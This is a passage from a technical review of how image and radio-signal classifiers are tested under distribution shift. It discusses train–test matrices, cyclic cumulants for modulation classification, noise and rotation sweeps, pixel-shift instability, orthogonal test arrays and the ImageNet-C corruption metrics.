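| −5 dB | 82.7% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| 0 dB | 92.8% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| 5 dB | 97.6% | 86.5% | 92.6% |
| 10 dB | 99.1% | 92.8% | 96.5% |
| 15 dB | 99.8% | 96.7% | 98.5% |

The training, validation and test sets all contained signals at these six SNRs, so every row is a fixed-setting accuracy. Accuracy drops 43 points between 15 dB and −10 dB because strong noise makes the task harder for any classifier, not because the noise was unfamiliar. The phases of 16PSK are only 22.5° apart, so noise that leaves BPSK recognisable can blur them together. The curve is useful for deciding how strong a signal must be before its label is worth trusting. Testing a shift in SNR would have required leaving some noise levels out of training.

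Suman and Qu (2026), in *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification*, used RadioML 2018.01A, a public dataset with 24 modulation schemes and 26 SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. They gave the training, validation and test sets equal shares of every SNR, which is good practice for measuring accuracy at each SNR because each measurement then uses many signals. They trained the network five times on different splits, found a mean accuracy of 62.6% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and wrote that "cross-validation confirmed the model's robustness". The small spread is evidence that the result does not depend on which signals landed in which set, but it has no bearing on new conditions because all five splits drew on the same 26 SNRs.

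Average accuracy also depends on which SNRs are included. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux, 2020) reported 89% on the same dataset with a different network, but left out the ten SNRs below 0 dB. That omission probably explains most of the difference from 62.6%. The SNR scale itself varies between datasets, because some developers count only the noise inside the signal's own frequency band and others count all the noise in the recording. For one dataset, Snoap estimated that the two methods give SNRs about 8 dB apart.

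Radar researchers use the same design. *AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for classifying 30 types of modulation inside radar pulses. Its training and test signals have the same five SNRs, from −6 to 6 dB.

### Factors missing from the grid

Tokluoglu and Keresteci's simulated signals have no frequency offset, and the simulated receiver samples each symbol at exactly the right moment. Because neither condition varies in the data, testing at more noise levels would not show whether the network is sensitive to changes in either. If a real receiver had an offset of one sixteenth of a turn per symbol, for example, the two phases of BPSK would drift through all sixteen phases of 16PSK.

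All three 2026 papers list factors they did not test. Tokluoglu and Keresteci plan to add fading, in which signal strength varies on the way to the receiver. Cocks and colleagues plan to add fading and echoes. Suman and Qu warn that their results may not hold for real radios, whose oscillators drift and so change the frequency offset.

Snoap tested two networks trained on RadioML 2018.01A. On test signals from the same dataset, their accuracy rose with the SNR, as usual. On signals from an independently generated dataset that contained many of the same modulation schemes, accuracy was about 20% at every SNR. The normal curve on the first dataset gave no sign of this failure. Someone who looked only at the slope of the second curve might conclude that noise does not matter.

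Networks trained on the independent dataset and tested on RadioML did somewhat better, reaching 50% to 60% accuracy at SNRs above about 0 dB. The independent dataset had more varied offsets, symbol rates and pulse shapes, which may have helped.

### A train–test matrix for two datasets

The independent dataset was CSPB.ML.2018. In 2022 its makers released a companion, CSPB.ML.2022, with the same eight modulation schemes but different signal settings. Each dataset contains 112,000 simulated signals of 32,768 samples.

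| Setting | CSPB.ML.2018 | CSPB.ML.2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency offset, in turns per sample | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Samples per symbol | 1 to 23 | 1 to 29 |
| SNR within the signal's band | 0 to 12 dB, centred on 9 | 1 to 18 dB, centred on 12 |

Latshaw, Popescu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Capsule Networks to Classify Digitally Modulated Signals with Raw I/Q Data*, trained capsule networks with a separate branch for each modulation scheme on the I and Q samples. They trained one network on each of two datasets, using 70% of the dataset for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. They then tested each network on the other dataset, and trained another network on a mixture of 80,000 signals from each dataset. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy.

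| Training data | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.7% | 27.9% | – |
| 2022 | 26.2% | 97.5% | – |
| Mixture | – | – | 94.5% |

Each column shows how much accuracy drops when a network is trained on the other dataset. On the 2022 signals, a network trained on them scored 97.5% and a network trained on the 2018 signals scored 27.9%, a difference of almost 70 points. On the 2018 signals, the difference was 67.5 points. Neither dataset is hard to classify, so nearly all of the drop comes from the change of dataset. Networks tested on the other dataset still did about twice as well as guessing, so they had learned something that applies to both.

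Training on the mixture brought accuracy back to 94.5%, about one percentage point below the average of the two within-dataset scores. Because training pooled the two datasets, this is again a fixed-setting accuracy. It shows that one network has enough capacity to handle both datasets, but not whether the network learned to ignore the offset or learned separate rules for offsets near zero and offsets between 0.01 and 0.02.

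A third dataset, CSPB.ML.2023, could distinguish these possibilities. Its offsets range from −0.2 to 0.2, and the offsets in the mixture cover only 3% of that range. Its list of schemes is slightly different, so a tester would have to compare results only on the shared ones. Snoap recommends the half of the dataset that contains single signals as a further test. Snoap also argues that a larger training set cannot solve the problem, because the possible combinations of signal settings are endless.

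### Which change caused the failure?

The two datasets differ in carrier frequency offset (CFO), symbol rate and SNR, so Latshaw and colleagues' matrix measures the combined effect of all three. They attribute the failure to "the different CFOs or symbol rates".

The ranges make some explanations less likely. When Latshaw and colleagues trained the network on the 2022 signals and tested it on the 2018 signals, it failed even though every symbol length in the test was inside the training range. Noise is also a poor explanation for the failure in the other direction. They had added noise to some signals to get more examples at low SNR, which gave ranges of −2 to 12 dB for the 2018 data and 3.5 to 14 dB for the 2022 data. For the network trained on the 2018 signals, most noise levels in the 2022 test were therefore inside the training range, and the rest were easier because their SNR was higher.

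Only the offset was entirely outside the training range in both directions. The network's first layer processes 22 samples at a time, and over that span the offset turns the phase by at most 8° in the 2018 signals but by about 80° to 160° in the 2022 signals. A pattern of phases that identifies a scheme in one dataset will therefore look quite different in the other, which could reduce accuracy.

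The offset is therefore the most likely cause, but the matrix is not enough to confirm this. The symbol lengths may be distributed differently within their shared range, or an unfamiliar offset may reduce accuracy only when combined with some other change.

### A sweep of the offset alone

Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux had already varied the offset on its own. They simulated a dataset called AugMod, with seven schemes, five SNRs from 0 to 40 dB, and random variation in phase, delay, pulse shape and sampling rate. They then generated a second version that added only a frequency offset of between one millionth and one half of the carrier frequency, in either direction.

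Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux trained a network on the signals without offsets and tested it on those with offsets. Accuracy began to fall at an offset of about $10^{-4}$ of the carrier frequency and collapsed at about $10^{-2}$. Since the offset was the only new factor, it must have caused the fall. A sweep like this also shows where the problem starts, which a comparison of two datasets cannot do. These thresholds do not carry over to the CSPB datasets, because they are fractions of the carrier frequency, whereas the CSPB offsets are in turns per sample.

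The length of the training signals also affected the network's tolerance of a frequency offset. A network trained only on signals of 1,024 samples lost accuracy more sharply than one trained on signals of varying length. An offset has more time to rotate the phase in a long signal. The researchers suggest that the fixed-length network had overfitted to long signals without this rotation.

They then retrained the network on signals with offsets, and accuracy at large offsets recovered. They plotted these results as a second curve on the same graph. Only the first curve measures accuracy under a shift. The second shows how difficult each offset is for a network trained on all of them, just as the usual SNR curve does for noise.

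Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux conclude that their network can classify signals with frequency shifts "even when they are out of the distribution given in the training set". Their curve supports this only for offsets up to about $10^{-4}$.

### Removing the offset before training

Another way to separate the effects of changes that occur together is to remove one of the changes. Snoap, a co-author of the capsule-network paper, estimated the centre frequency of every signal in the two CSPB datasets, shifted the signal to zero frequency, filtered out noise outside its band, and scaled the total power to one. Snoap then retrained the same kind of capsule network.

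When trained on the 2018 signals, it scored 67.7% on them and 68.0% on the 2022 signals. When trained on the 2022 signals, it scored 72.1% on them and 62.5% on the 2018 signals. The scores across datasets had more than doubled, which suggests that the offset had caused much of the failure, although the filtering may have contributed.

But accuracy within each dataset had fallen by 25 to 30 points. The network trained on the 2018 signals now kept almost all of its accuracy on the 2022 signals, but that accuracy was too low for most users. Removing most of the offset also did not make the network reliable, because the result still depended on how the signals were scaled. When Snoap scaled the power of the signal alone to one, instead of the combined power of signal and noise, the network trained on the 2018 signals scored only 34.5% on the 2022 signals.

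### Cyclic cumulants

Snoap had more success by changing the network's inputs to cyclic cumulants. The bits in a digital signal are unpredictable, but the symbols follow a regular clock, so some of the signal's statistics vary periodically. Cyclic cumulants measure the strength of these patterns.

BPSK, for example, has two symbols, which we can write as 1 and −1. Squaring turns both into 1, which removes the random data and leaves a steady tone at twice the frequency offset. QPSK, whose symbols are 1, −1, $i$ and $-i$, needs the fourth power instead. The powers at which tones appear, and the strength of those tones, therefore help identify the scheme.

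In general, the patterns appear at the frequencies

$$\alpha = (n-2m)f_0 \pm \frac{k}{T_0},$$

where $n$ is the number of copies of the signal multiplied together, $m$ is the number of those copies with the sign of Q reversed, $T_0$ is the duration of a symbol, and $k$ is a whole number from 0 to 5. A change in the offset $f_0$ moves a pattern to another frequency but leaves its strength unchanged. The cumulant is what remains of the pattern after subtracting the part that products of fewer copies already explain.

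To find the patterns, the software first has to estimate the offset and the symbol rate, following steps described in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Capsule Networks and Cyclic Cumulants* (Snoap, Popescu and colleagues, 2023). It locates the signal's band, shifts it roughly to zero frequency, and searches for repeating patterns among products of two copies of the signal. From these it estimates the symbol rate and, for some schemes, a more precise offset. If the patterns that would reveal the offset are missing, it raises the signal to the fourth power and looks for tones there. It can then calculate the cumulants at the right frequencies. The network receives 165 cumulants, scaled for the signal's power, instead of the 32,768 samples.

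In the dissertation, Snoap compares networks trained on cumulants with a new run of the network trained on raw samples:

| Classifier | Training data | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 2018 | 97.5% | 23.7% |
| Raw samples | 2022 | 25.7% | 97.7% |
| Cyclic cumulants | 2018 | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Cyclic cumulants | 2022 | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Comparison with theoretical cumulants | None | 82.0% | 82.0% |

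On the 2022 signals, the cumulant network trained on the 2018 signals was slightly more accurate than the one trained on the 2022 signals. On the 2018 signals, training on the 2022 signals instead lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. With test sets of 28,000 and 112,000 signals, the 95% interval for this loss is about 0.3 to 1.1 points, well within a non-inferiority margin of 2 points. The calculation is more trustworthy here than for bearings because the simulator generated each signal separately, but it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs.

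Within each dataset, the cumulant networks were about 5 points less accurate than the raw-sample network. A developer who tested only within datasets would therefore have chosen the raw-sample network, which is far worse on the other dataset. The bearing researchers found similar reversals when they replaced a leaky test with one on new bearings.

Most of the remaining errors were among the QAM schemes. When tested on the 2018 signals, the cumulant network trained on the 2022 signals recognised only 74% of 256QAM signals and 62.3% of 64QAM signals, but more than 99% of the signals for each of the other five schemes.

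The classifier in the last row of the table is not trained. It compares the measured cumulants with the theoretical values for each scheme, so it is not limited by a training range. It scores equally on the two datasets, which is further evidence that the stability comes from the cumulants and not from anything particular to the trained networks. It is about 10 points less accurate than the networks, so training on cumulants is still worthwhile.

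### SNR as a second cause

Snoap also built a network that calculates its own rough substitutes for the cumulants. Special layers square the signal, cube it and compute its spectrum. The input was again the re-centred signal with its total power scaled to one. Trained on the 2018 signals, this network scored 89.8% on them and 78.2% on the 2022 signals. Trained on the 2022 signals, it scored 86.7% on them and 77.1% on the 2018 signals.

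The three QAM schemes lost accuracy when the dataset changed, while the other five schemes kept nearly all of theirs. Snoap attributes the QAM losses to the power scaling. The QAM schemes are so similar that the network needs the correct signal power to distinguish them, but scaling signal and noise together makes the signal power depend on the SNR, which differs between the datasets.

A second version scaled the signal power alone for some of its layers. After training on the 2018 signals, it scored 90.4% on those signals and 86.1% on the 2022 signals. After training on the 2022 signals, it scored 92.1% on those signals and 88.3% on the 2018 signals. The loss from training on the other dataset fell from 8.5 points to 6.0 on the 2022 signals and from 12.7 points to 2.1 on the 2018 signals. Snoap changed other layers too, so the scaling may not explain the whole improvement. But the pattern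 of errors suggests that the SNR also contributed to losses between the datasets, at least for QAM, so a single label such as "offset failure" would probably leave out part of the cause.

### Limits of the cumulant results

The two datasets were not strictly held out during this work. Snoap chose the structure of the cumulant network by scoring many generated candidates on test data, and designed the second network with special layers after the first had failed on QAM. Both choices can inflate the scores. They are unlikely to explain the gap between 93.1% and 23.7%, but a difference of a few points between two designs is less certain. A test on CSPB.ML.2023, with the structure and settings already fixed, would be stronger evidence.

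The cumulants also depend on good estimates of the offset and symbol rate, which are easier to get from long signals. Snoap's signals have 32,768 samples each, compared with 1,024 for those in RadioML 2018.01A. In Snoap's two examples, calculating the cumulants on a laptop took 0.10 to 0.18 seconds per signal, which may be too slow for some receivers.

The mathematical reason that cumulants are insensitive to the offset does not apply to every change in a radio channel. When a signal reaches the receiver by several paths, for example after reflecting off buildings, the copies overlap and change the cumulants. Snoap notes that earlier researchers found that such echoes affect classifiers based on cumulants, and Snoap, Popescu and colleagues list tests with random echoes among the work still to do.

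## Noise and rotation: between, beyond and across the tested levels

The two main radio datasets differed in several ways, so researchers needed further experiments to find out which difference mattered. With images, a tester can change only one thing, such as the amount of noise in a picture or the angle at which it is turned. The strength of the shift is then an exact number, and the label stays correct as long as a person can still recognise the picture.

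An exact scale also lets a tester try levels that the training data left out. Testing between two training levels measures interpolation, and testing beyond the strongest one measures extrapolation. When several factors vary, the tester must also choose which combinations to test.

### Training in weak noise and testing in stronger noise

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, made ten noisy versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding a random number to every pixel. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the standard deviation of these numbers was 0.08 at level 1 and rose in equal steps to 0.80 at level 10. Level 0 was the original digits.

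They trained models only on levels 0 and 1. Besides ordinary training, they tried more than 20 methods meant to help a model cope with new conditions. Mixup, for instance, trains on blends of two images, and VREx penalises a model for doing better at one training level than at another. They trained 20 models per method, with different settings and random starting values. The table gives the percentage of digits that some of these models classified correctly. It covers a small network and ResNet-50, a common image network about 70 times as large. Guessing would give about 10%.

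| Training method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| SD | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

The noise grows by a quarter from level 4 to level 5, and the small network with ordinary training lost 30 points of accuracy. ResNet-50 with the SD method was trained on the same levels and scored 92.4% at level 5, so the digits are still readable there and most of the small network's loss was avoidable.

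The level-4 scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues also used them to choose the models. For each method, they picked the best three of 20 models at level 4 and reported the average of those three at every level. This suited their question of whether the best models in mild noise are still good in stronger noise, but it probably exaggerates the drop from level 4 to level 5. They didn't use level 5 or 6 to pick models, and between those two levels the scores from ordinary training still fell by 21 points with the small network and 29 with ResNet-50.

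The three ResNet-50 models with ordinary training also show that models can score almost the same at one level and very differently at a higher one. At level 4, the reported spread in their accuracy was 0.3 points, so a tester who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer one of them. At level 6, the spread was 14.6 points.

### Rankings that change with level and network

With the small network, CAD was the best of the nine methods in the published comparison at level 4, but Mixup was best at levels 5 and 6. CAD's lead at level 4 is small enough to be chance, but the effect of changing the network is too large for that. When Li and colleagues used ResNet-50 instead, CAD fell from first to eighth at level 4, VREx fell from third to last, and ordinary training rose from eighth to second. So anyone claiming that a method is robust to noise has to specify the network as well as the noise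 level.

To look for a reason, Li and colleagues made heat maps of which parts of each image most affected the output. The ordinarily trained model and the CAD model were both highly accurate on clean digits, but the first relied on small local details and the second more on the overall shape. Noise destroys small details first. This would explain why two models can score alike in mild noise but differ in stronger noise, although a few heat maps are only suggestive evidence.

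The same thing happens with more realistic changes. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change to pictures, such as snow, fog or a painted style, at five strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. With the painted style, the network ViT lost the least accuracy at low strength and the most at high strength. An average over all strengths, which many benchmarks report, would hide this reversal.

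They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier first gets it wrong:

$$s = \min\{S : f(X(S)) \neq c\},$$

where $X(S)$ is the image at strength $S$, $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the correct class. With snow, the failure points were spread over the whole scale. With a cartoon style, most were near strength 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is itself one of the classes.

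In another test by Dünkel and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classifier stayed about 95% accurate on generated images with snow, rain or fog up to strength 1.5, and began to lose accuracy at 2.0. A sweep that ended at 1.5 would have missed the drop. The results are less certain because the image generator may change more than the weather, but the researchers filtered out images that no longer showed the right object. In a check with human viewers, about 1% of the remaining images were still wrong.

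### Training in strong noise and testing in weak noise

Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained under the hardest conditions can also handle easier ones. They trained models on clean images plus one shifted level, then tested them at all the levels in between. Models trained on clean digits and strong noise were generally also more accurate in mild noise.

Training on both upright digits and digits turned by 80° failed to preserve accuracy at the angles in between. At the smallest angles, these models could do worse than models trained on upright digits alone. Li and colleagues split a fixed set of 60,000 images between the training levels, so the models trained on both angles probably saw only half as many upright digits, which may explain part of the loss. A third dataset had small photographs that became both darker and noisier. Training on clean photographs and level 5 preserved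 accuracy at the levels in between, but training on clean photographs and level 10 did not, and it also lowered accuracy on the clean photographs.

Noise and rotation probably differ because any feature that survives strong noise also survives weak noise, whereas nothing similar holds for angles. A digit turned by 80° looks very different from an upright one, and learning to read both need not help at 40°. So a tester with good scores at both ends of a scale still needs to measure the middle, unless there is a reason, as there is with noise, to think that a classifier that handles the strong case will also handle milder ones.

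### CLIP and other pre-trained models

Many developers now start from a network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, is a well-known example. Li and colleagues left such networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their outputs, a method called linear probing.

On clean digits, the CLIP classifier was as accurate as a network trained from scratch. At level 1, the weakest noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP was more than 40 percentage points less accurate than that network. On rotated digits, the CLIP classifier was only slightly worse at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training pictures contain many tilted objects but hardly any with this kind of noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training pictures, because the network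 trained from scratch could also adjust all its layers to digits and the CLIP network could not.

Adding mildly noisy digits to the simple classifier's training data could greatly improve a pre-trained network's results. The network's outputs therefore already contained the information needed to read noisy digits, but the classifier had not learned to use it.

CLIP does better on photographs than on noisy digits, which are an unusual input for it. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a blur like that of frosted glass lowered a larger CLIP model's accuracy by 9.4% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This loss is real but much smaller than the collapse on digits.

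### Between the tested angles

A classifier can score the same at every level of a sweep while failing on different images at each one. Suppose it is 90% accurate at each of 31 angles. If the same 10% of images always fail, 90% of the images are classified correctly at every angle. If failures at different angles are independent, only $0.9^{31} \approx 4\%$ are.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured this difference for the networks of that time. They turned images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. Their grid had five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. Worst-of-grid accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right at all 775.

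| Images | Unchanged | One random shift and rotation | Worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

For ImageNet photographs, they also plotted the angles at which the classifier got each image wrong. These angles had gaps between them, so the classifier could be right at 10°, wrong at 12° and right again at 14°. A failure point like that of Dünkel and colleagues would be of little use for such an image, because the classifier may be right again at the next setting.

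A remedy can also raise one of the two kinds of score much more than the other. When Engstrom and colleagues added random shifts and rotations to the ImageNet training data, accuracy under a random change rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but worst-of-grid accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. They then applied ten random changes to each training image and trained on the version on which the network performed worst, which raised worst-of-grid accuracy to 52.8%.

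Which score matters depends on the use. For someone sorting holiday photographs, each taken at one angle, accuracy under a random change better predicts how the classifier will perform. Worst-case accuracy matters more if an attacker can choose the angle, or if a camera follows an object through many angles and a single error would be serious.

A worst-case score also depends on how many settings the tester tries. The standard ImageNet network scored 31.4% on the full grid but 47.8% with only ten random settings. Beyond some point, a finer grid makes little difference. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly compared with a coarser one.

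### One-pixel shifts

Even a shift too small to see can change a classifier's output. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved or resized images by one pixel and found that the network's top prediction changed for up to 30% of them. The rates were highest when they shrank the image and placed it on a larger background, which was not done in the networks' training. When they used a kind of cropping common in training, the rate was between 5% and 14% for two of the networks.

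They traced much of the problem to the way these networks reduce the size of an image. After some stages, the network keeps only some positions, such as every second one. In InceptionResNetV2, these reductions multiply to a factor of 60. If an object moves by exactly 60 pixels, its pattern moves by one position on the final grid and otherwise stays the same. If it moves by 7 pixels, the pattern can land between two positions, and its values change. The values stay exactly the same for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ shifts.

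Testing at regular intervals can miss the shifts at which this network is unstable. A sweep over shifts of 0, 60 and 120 pixels would test only shifts at which it is stable, and adding more images would not help. Choosing some test levels at random or using uneven steps would reduce this risk.

### Shifts and rotations in newer models

Newer networks are more stable, but one-pixel shifts still change some of their labels. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test with realistic shifts, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 5.5% of images with ResNet-50 and 2.4% with DINOv2, which was trained on a far larger collection. For 13.6% of images with ResNet-50 and 6.6% with DINOv2, at least one such shift changed the label.

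Shifman and Weiss reduced the problem without retraining. Their software scores every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the picture moves by a pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same input. With DINOv2, the share of images whose classification a one-pixel shift could change fell to 1.2%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. Snoap likewise removed a change before it reached the network, by re-centring the radio signals.

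Chatbots that accept images have a similar weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted each of 560 pictures sideways in eight ways, by 4 to 16 pixels, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question about every version of a picture. The answer changed for 8% of the shifted pictures, and 19% of the originals had at least one shift that changed it. If the changes had been independent across shifts, that 19% would have been about 49%, so the instability is concentrated in a minority of pictures. A user could find many of them by asking twice with slightly different crops.

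Accuracy alone would barely show these changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on a small version of the open model Qwen3-VL. Shifting the pictures turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of 76. Someone who needs consistent answers should therefore count changed answers as well as errors.

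### Enough images at each level

With a fixed number of test samples, a finer grid leaves fewer for each level. For example, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points measured on the surface of a three-dimensional object. The classifiers include RIConv++, which is designed to be insensitive to rotation, and PointNet++, which learns from altered copies of the training data. The sweep covers 36 angles around each of four axes, or 144 cells.

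In a first version with 30 objects per cell, PointNet++ seemed to fall behind only after an angle between 10° and 110°, depending on the axis. With 300 objects per cell, it was behind at every angle, including 0°. For rotations around the vertical axis, the gap was always between 7 and 13 points.

With 30 objects, each error lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and the standard error was between 3 and 8 points. Even with good estimates, about 7 of 144 cells will lie outside their 95% intervals by chance. A tester who sees a sudden drop at one level should repeat that level with new images before believing it.

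### Combinations of five factors

So far each test has varied noise or position alone, or a shift and a rotation together. Real images can differ in more ways. Five factors, such as noise, rotation, blur, brightness and size, each at four levels from 0 (normal) to 3 (extreme), give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. That is usually too many to test each one well.

The common shortcut, which Higdon criticised in radar tests, is to change one factor at a time. Here it takes 16 tests, one with everything normal and three for each factor. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, and each has $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of levels, such as "noise 2 with rotation 3", for a total of 160. The normal test covers 10 of these. Each of the other 15 tests adds 4, because it combines one changed factor with four normal ones, so the shortcut covers 70 in total. It misses the 90 pairs in which both factors are away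 from normal.

An orthogonal array covers all 160 pairs with the same number of tests. Each cell in the array below is one test. Its row sets the noise, its column sets the rotation, and its three digits set the blur, brightness and size, in that order.

| | Rotation 0 | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0 | 000 | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| Noise 1 | 111 | 032 | 320 | 203 |
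| Noise 2 | 222 | 301 | 013 | 130 |
| Noise 3 | 333 | 210 | 102 | 021 |

Any two levels of different factors occur together in exactly one test. For example, blur 3 and brightness 0 occur together only in the test with noise 2 and rotation 1. Each test covers 10 such pairs, so the 16 tests cover all 160, and fewer tests could not cover them all.

The array covers only 160 of the 640 possible triples of levels, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular levels are combined. Covering all the triples takes at least 64 tests. The array is also less useful for finding the cause of a problem than for detecting it. If accuracy collapses in one test, the cause could be any of the five levels, any of the 10 pairs or something more complex. To find it, the tester has to return the factors to normal one by one and see when accuracy recovers. One-at-a-time tests are easier to interpret,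 so a sensible plan is to run both sets, which takes 31 tests because they share the normal one.

For many combinations of factor and level counts, no such perfect array exists. Testers then use a covering array, which includes every pair at least once and some pairs more than once.

### When two changes occur together

The results of Engstrom and colleagues show how much the missing pairs can matter. On CIFAR-10, a random shift alone lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and a random rotation alone by 17.3, a total of 21.4, but the two together lowered it by 31.7. The gap was larger for the worst cases on MNIST. The classifier labelled at least 61% of the digits correctly under every tested shift alone and every tested rotation alone, but only 26% under every combination. So at least 35% of the digits were misclassified only when they were both shifted and rotated.

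The effect of a rotation can also depend on what the picture shows. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots whether one image was a rotated copy of another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99% of the rotated copies when the images were photographs, 85% when they were sketches of the same kinds of object, and 70% when they were handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The characters were rotated by different angles from those used for the photographs and sketches, so the 70% is not strictly comparable. Still, a test on photographs alone would have suggested that the model had no difficulty with rotation.

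Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest study of combined changes, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They applied the three kinds of shift defined by Wiles and colleagues (shortcuts, rare attribute values and unseen ones) to different attributes of the same images. For instance, an object's colour might predict its shape in the training set while one background colour was missing from that set.

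Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. But the shortcut was by far the hardest kind, harder on its own than the other two together, and adding a second shift to it caused almost no further loss of accuracy. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the harder shift in a combination tends to dominate.

This may partly be a floor effect. In one dataset, the task is to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and a shortcut links each shape to one colour in 99% of the training images. A model that classifies by colour alone will score 33% in a test where all colours are equally common, which is no better than guessing, so a missing background can hardly lower its score further. The comparison also rests mainly on two datasets, because only those had enough images to give every combination a training set of the same size.

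Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others. This is compatible with the finding by Wiles and colleagues that the best method depends on the shift, because a method can be better than average on every shift without being the best on any of them.

On CIFAR-10, shifts and rotations together reduced accuracy by almost twice as much as the harder of the two changes alone. Testing each change separately therefore cannot replace testing the combination. If a user expects two changes together, such as noise in dark photographs, the test grid should include that pair.

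## Corrupted photographs: when the test grid becomes the target

Most researchers in the earlier examples chose their own noise levels, angles or loads, which makes their scores hard to compare. A published grid solves this problem because everyone tests on the same images. But developers then know the test conditions in advance and can pick training methods that suit those conditions.

The best-known published grid is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from ImageNet's validation photographs. They wrote programs that damage a photograph in 15 ways, each at five severities, for a total of 75 conditions:

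- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Developers may train on ImageNet, any other data, and other distortions, but they should not train on the test corruptions. If they do, they should say so. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter, for choosing between models.

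ImageNet-C fills one row of a train–test matrix, because the model is trained on clean photographs and tested under 75 other conditions. This test is much more demanding than one that follows pooled training, as long as the conditions are new to the model.

### Mean corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of photographs that a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and then average over the 15 corruptions:

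$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

The result is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds to those on clean photographs:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

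mCE and relative mCE can rank the same models in opposite orders. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100, but a relative mCE of 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. It made fewer errors on corrupted photographs mainly because it made fewer on clean ones (23.9% against 43.5%). Corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

Both versions average over severities, which can hide a complete failure. The error rates below are invented and cover one corruption.

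| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| A | 10% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 200 |
| B | 10% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 45% | 100% | 200 |

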